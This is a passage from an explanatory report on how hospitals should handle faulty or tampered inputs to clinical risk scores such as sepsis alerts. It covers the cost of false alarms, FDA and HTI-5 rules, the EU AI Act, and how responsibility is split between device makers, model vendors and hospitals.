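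Restoring an earlier model is necessary only if the current model was trained on the affected data or has itself been altered. The earlier model needs testing on recent, clean records before it goes back into use, because it may not handle codes or medical tests introduced since.

The hospital should tell the device maker and the model vendor as soon as it has good evidence, since other hospitals may have the same problem. FDA rules give an American hospital ten working days to notify both the agency and the manufacturer of a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. It does not have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, so it may never report a silent error unless it can connect the error to an injured patient.

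### The cost of a false alarm

Switching off a useful score also harms patients. In the invented example in the previous section, a sepsis model prevented 60 cases of septic shock among 1,000 patients. Suppose a hospital with 25 new patients a day turned that model off for two weeks while it investigated one of its 50 monitors. About 350 patients would go without the model, and 21 more of them would develop shock. If the hospital left the model on, about 7 of those patients would be attached to the suspect monitor. Even if the monitor was faulty and its false readings suppressed every alert for those 7, there would be less than half an extra case of shock, on average.

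Replacing the monitor and leaving the model on is clearly better than either alternative. If every monitor is suspect, the hospital could lower the alert threshold for a while. In the logistic model, a threshold of 4.6% would restore the alerts lost to a 3-point bias, but if the monitors turned out to be accurate, staff would answer many unnecessary alerts.

The monitor charts will probably raise frequent false alarms, so the hospital should reserve the full procedure for cases where a quick swap or bench test finds an error.

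### What American law requires of manufacturers

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out the main security duties. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a company seeking authorisation for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The company must also submit a plan to find and fix weaknesses after sale. These duties apply to many AI devices and to networked monitors. The FDA issued final guidance on them in February 2026.

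Guidance specific to AI is less settled. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published that January, covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring in use. Mitra and colleagues note that the threats it lists include data poisoning, model evasion and performance drift caused by an attacker. It is still a draft, and even final guidance only makes recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing the AI draft a top priority for the next 12 months. The pulse oximeter guidance is on the second-tier list.

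To cover retraining, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Rotalinti and colleagues add that a plan should include a way to reverse an update that makes the model worse, which hospitals also need after a poisoning attack.

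### Risk scores that are not regulated as devices

These duties apply only to software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from that category. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional and let them independently review the basis for its recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that it must not analyse medical images or signals from a laboratory test device or a monitoring system.

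In January 2026, it became less clear whether a clinical risk score qualifies for the exclusion. The FDA's 2022 guidance had said that software producing a risk score did not qualify. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* says the new version drops this statement and includes a risk score among the examples for which the agency does not intend to enforce its rules. The National Law Review found that the FDA had also removed most, but not all, of the language treating software for urgent decisions as a device. On 29 January, the agency replaced the new version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

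A sepsis alert is probably still a device. The training organisation CITI Program lists sepsis alarms and software that interprets continuous monitoring data among the FDA's examples of devices. The case for exclusion is better for a score that estimates a patient's long-term risk from a few recorded facts. Many hospital deterioration scores lie between the two, and their developers have to judge for themselves whether they are devices.

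Until now, a separate set of rules has partly filled this gap. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified EHR software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including the data used to train it, its known limits, how the developer tested it and how it would be monitored. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

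The US health department removed these requirements on 26 October 2026 in a rule known as HTI-5. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule is much narrower than the original proposal. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements but removed 14. The final rule still includes the change to AI information. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

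Lower costs may help small software companies, and a vendor can still publish the information voluntarily. But a hospital investigating a strange score would want the information that the rule no longer requires vendors to provide. Hospitals will now have to ask for it in their contracts.

### The European AI Act

European law will be more explicit about false inputs. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, and to have suitable protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. Developers of systems that keep learning must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later training. Article 26 requires hospitals, as users, to monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and, where they control the input data, make sure it suits the system's purpose.

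None of this applies to hospital risk models yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act names, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk, so most risk models would probably have until August 2028. Existing European medical device law applies in the meantime.

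### A fault between three organisations

| Organisation | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The sensor, the device's software and its updates | Which risk models use the readings |
| Model vendor | The model, its training data and its updates | Which devices produced the inputs |
| Hospital | Purchases, the interface engine and often the alert threshold | The device's program and the model's training data |

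Suppose a software update makes a monitor read 1 point higher. The device maker tests it and finds that it still meets the accuracy limit of 3 or 4 points. The vendor has not changed the model, so it has nothing to test. The hospital confirms that readings still reach the record. All three organisations have done their own checks correctly, but one point is enough to cancel the urgent review for the ward patient in the earlier NEWS2 example. The mammography update caused trouble in much the same way, but the threefold rise in recalls was easy to notice.

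Rotalinti and colleagues say that new regulatory guidance gives the manufacturer or software provider the main responsibility for monitoring a model in use. Regulators mostly check that this monitoring exists rather than do it themselves. But a vendor can't monitor a model without the hospital's outcome data, and it can't test a bedside monitor on a ward. Only the hospital can check the patient, the monitor's screen, the record and the score against one another. The hospital therefore has to test the whole chain from monitor to score after any update. It also needs contracts that oblige the device maker and the model vendor to announce updates, supply logs and keep earlier versions available.

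Responsibility is even less clear when a hospital trains its own version of a vendor's model, as Mass General Brigham did. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by former FDA head Scott Gottlieb for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models need some regulation, but not the same regulation as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for the article agreed.

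The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups want new ways to monitor AI devices after sale, while others think existing law is flexible enough. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether its powers over monitoring after deployment need to change.

### How many organisations check

In the survey of FDA summaries mentioned earlier, Mitra and colleagues found that over 65% of AI devices had no stated security assessment method or an inadequate one. These public summaries are much shorter than the full applications, so some manufacturers may have done security work that they did not describe there. The count, with data up to April 2025, also includes devices authorised long before the current security law. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little a hospital can learn before buying a device than of how many devices are insecure. The same paper cites an FBI notice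 that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical weaknesses.

Hospitals' own monitoring also seems limited. In a survey by HIMSS, a health technology association, 31% of respondents said their organisation actively monitored the use of AI, 52% said it did not and 17% did not know, according to HealthExec's *HIMSS survey report*. The question was about how staff use AI, including misuse and data leaks, so respondents could have answered yes even if their organisation had never compared a sepsis score with patients' outcomes.

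Two reports from November 2026 suggest that the problem remains. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) covers a study by the security company DNSFilter, which found that health care organisations rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully. The organisations recognised some of the risks but did too little to make sure the tools worked properly. DNSFilter sells security services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 151 health care leaders, 70% of whom had found a tool built with AI that was handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. These tools may not be risk models, which most hospitals buy openly from their EHR vendor. But if an unrecorded tool copies or changes readings before they are used to calculate a score, an investigator who works from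 the official list of systems will not check it.
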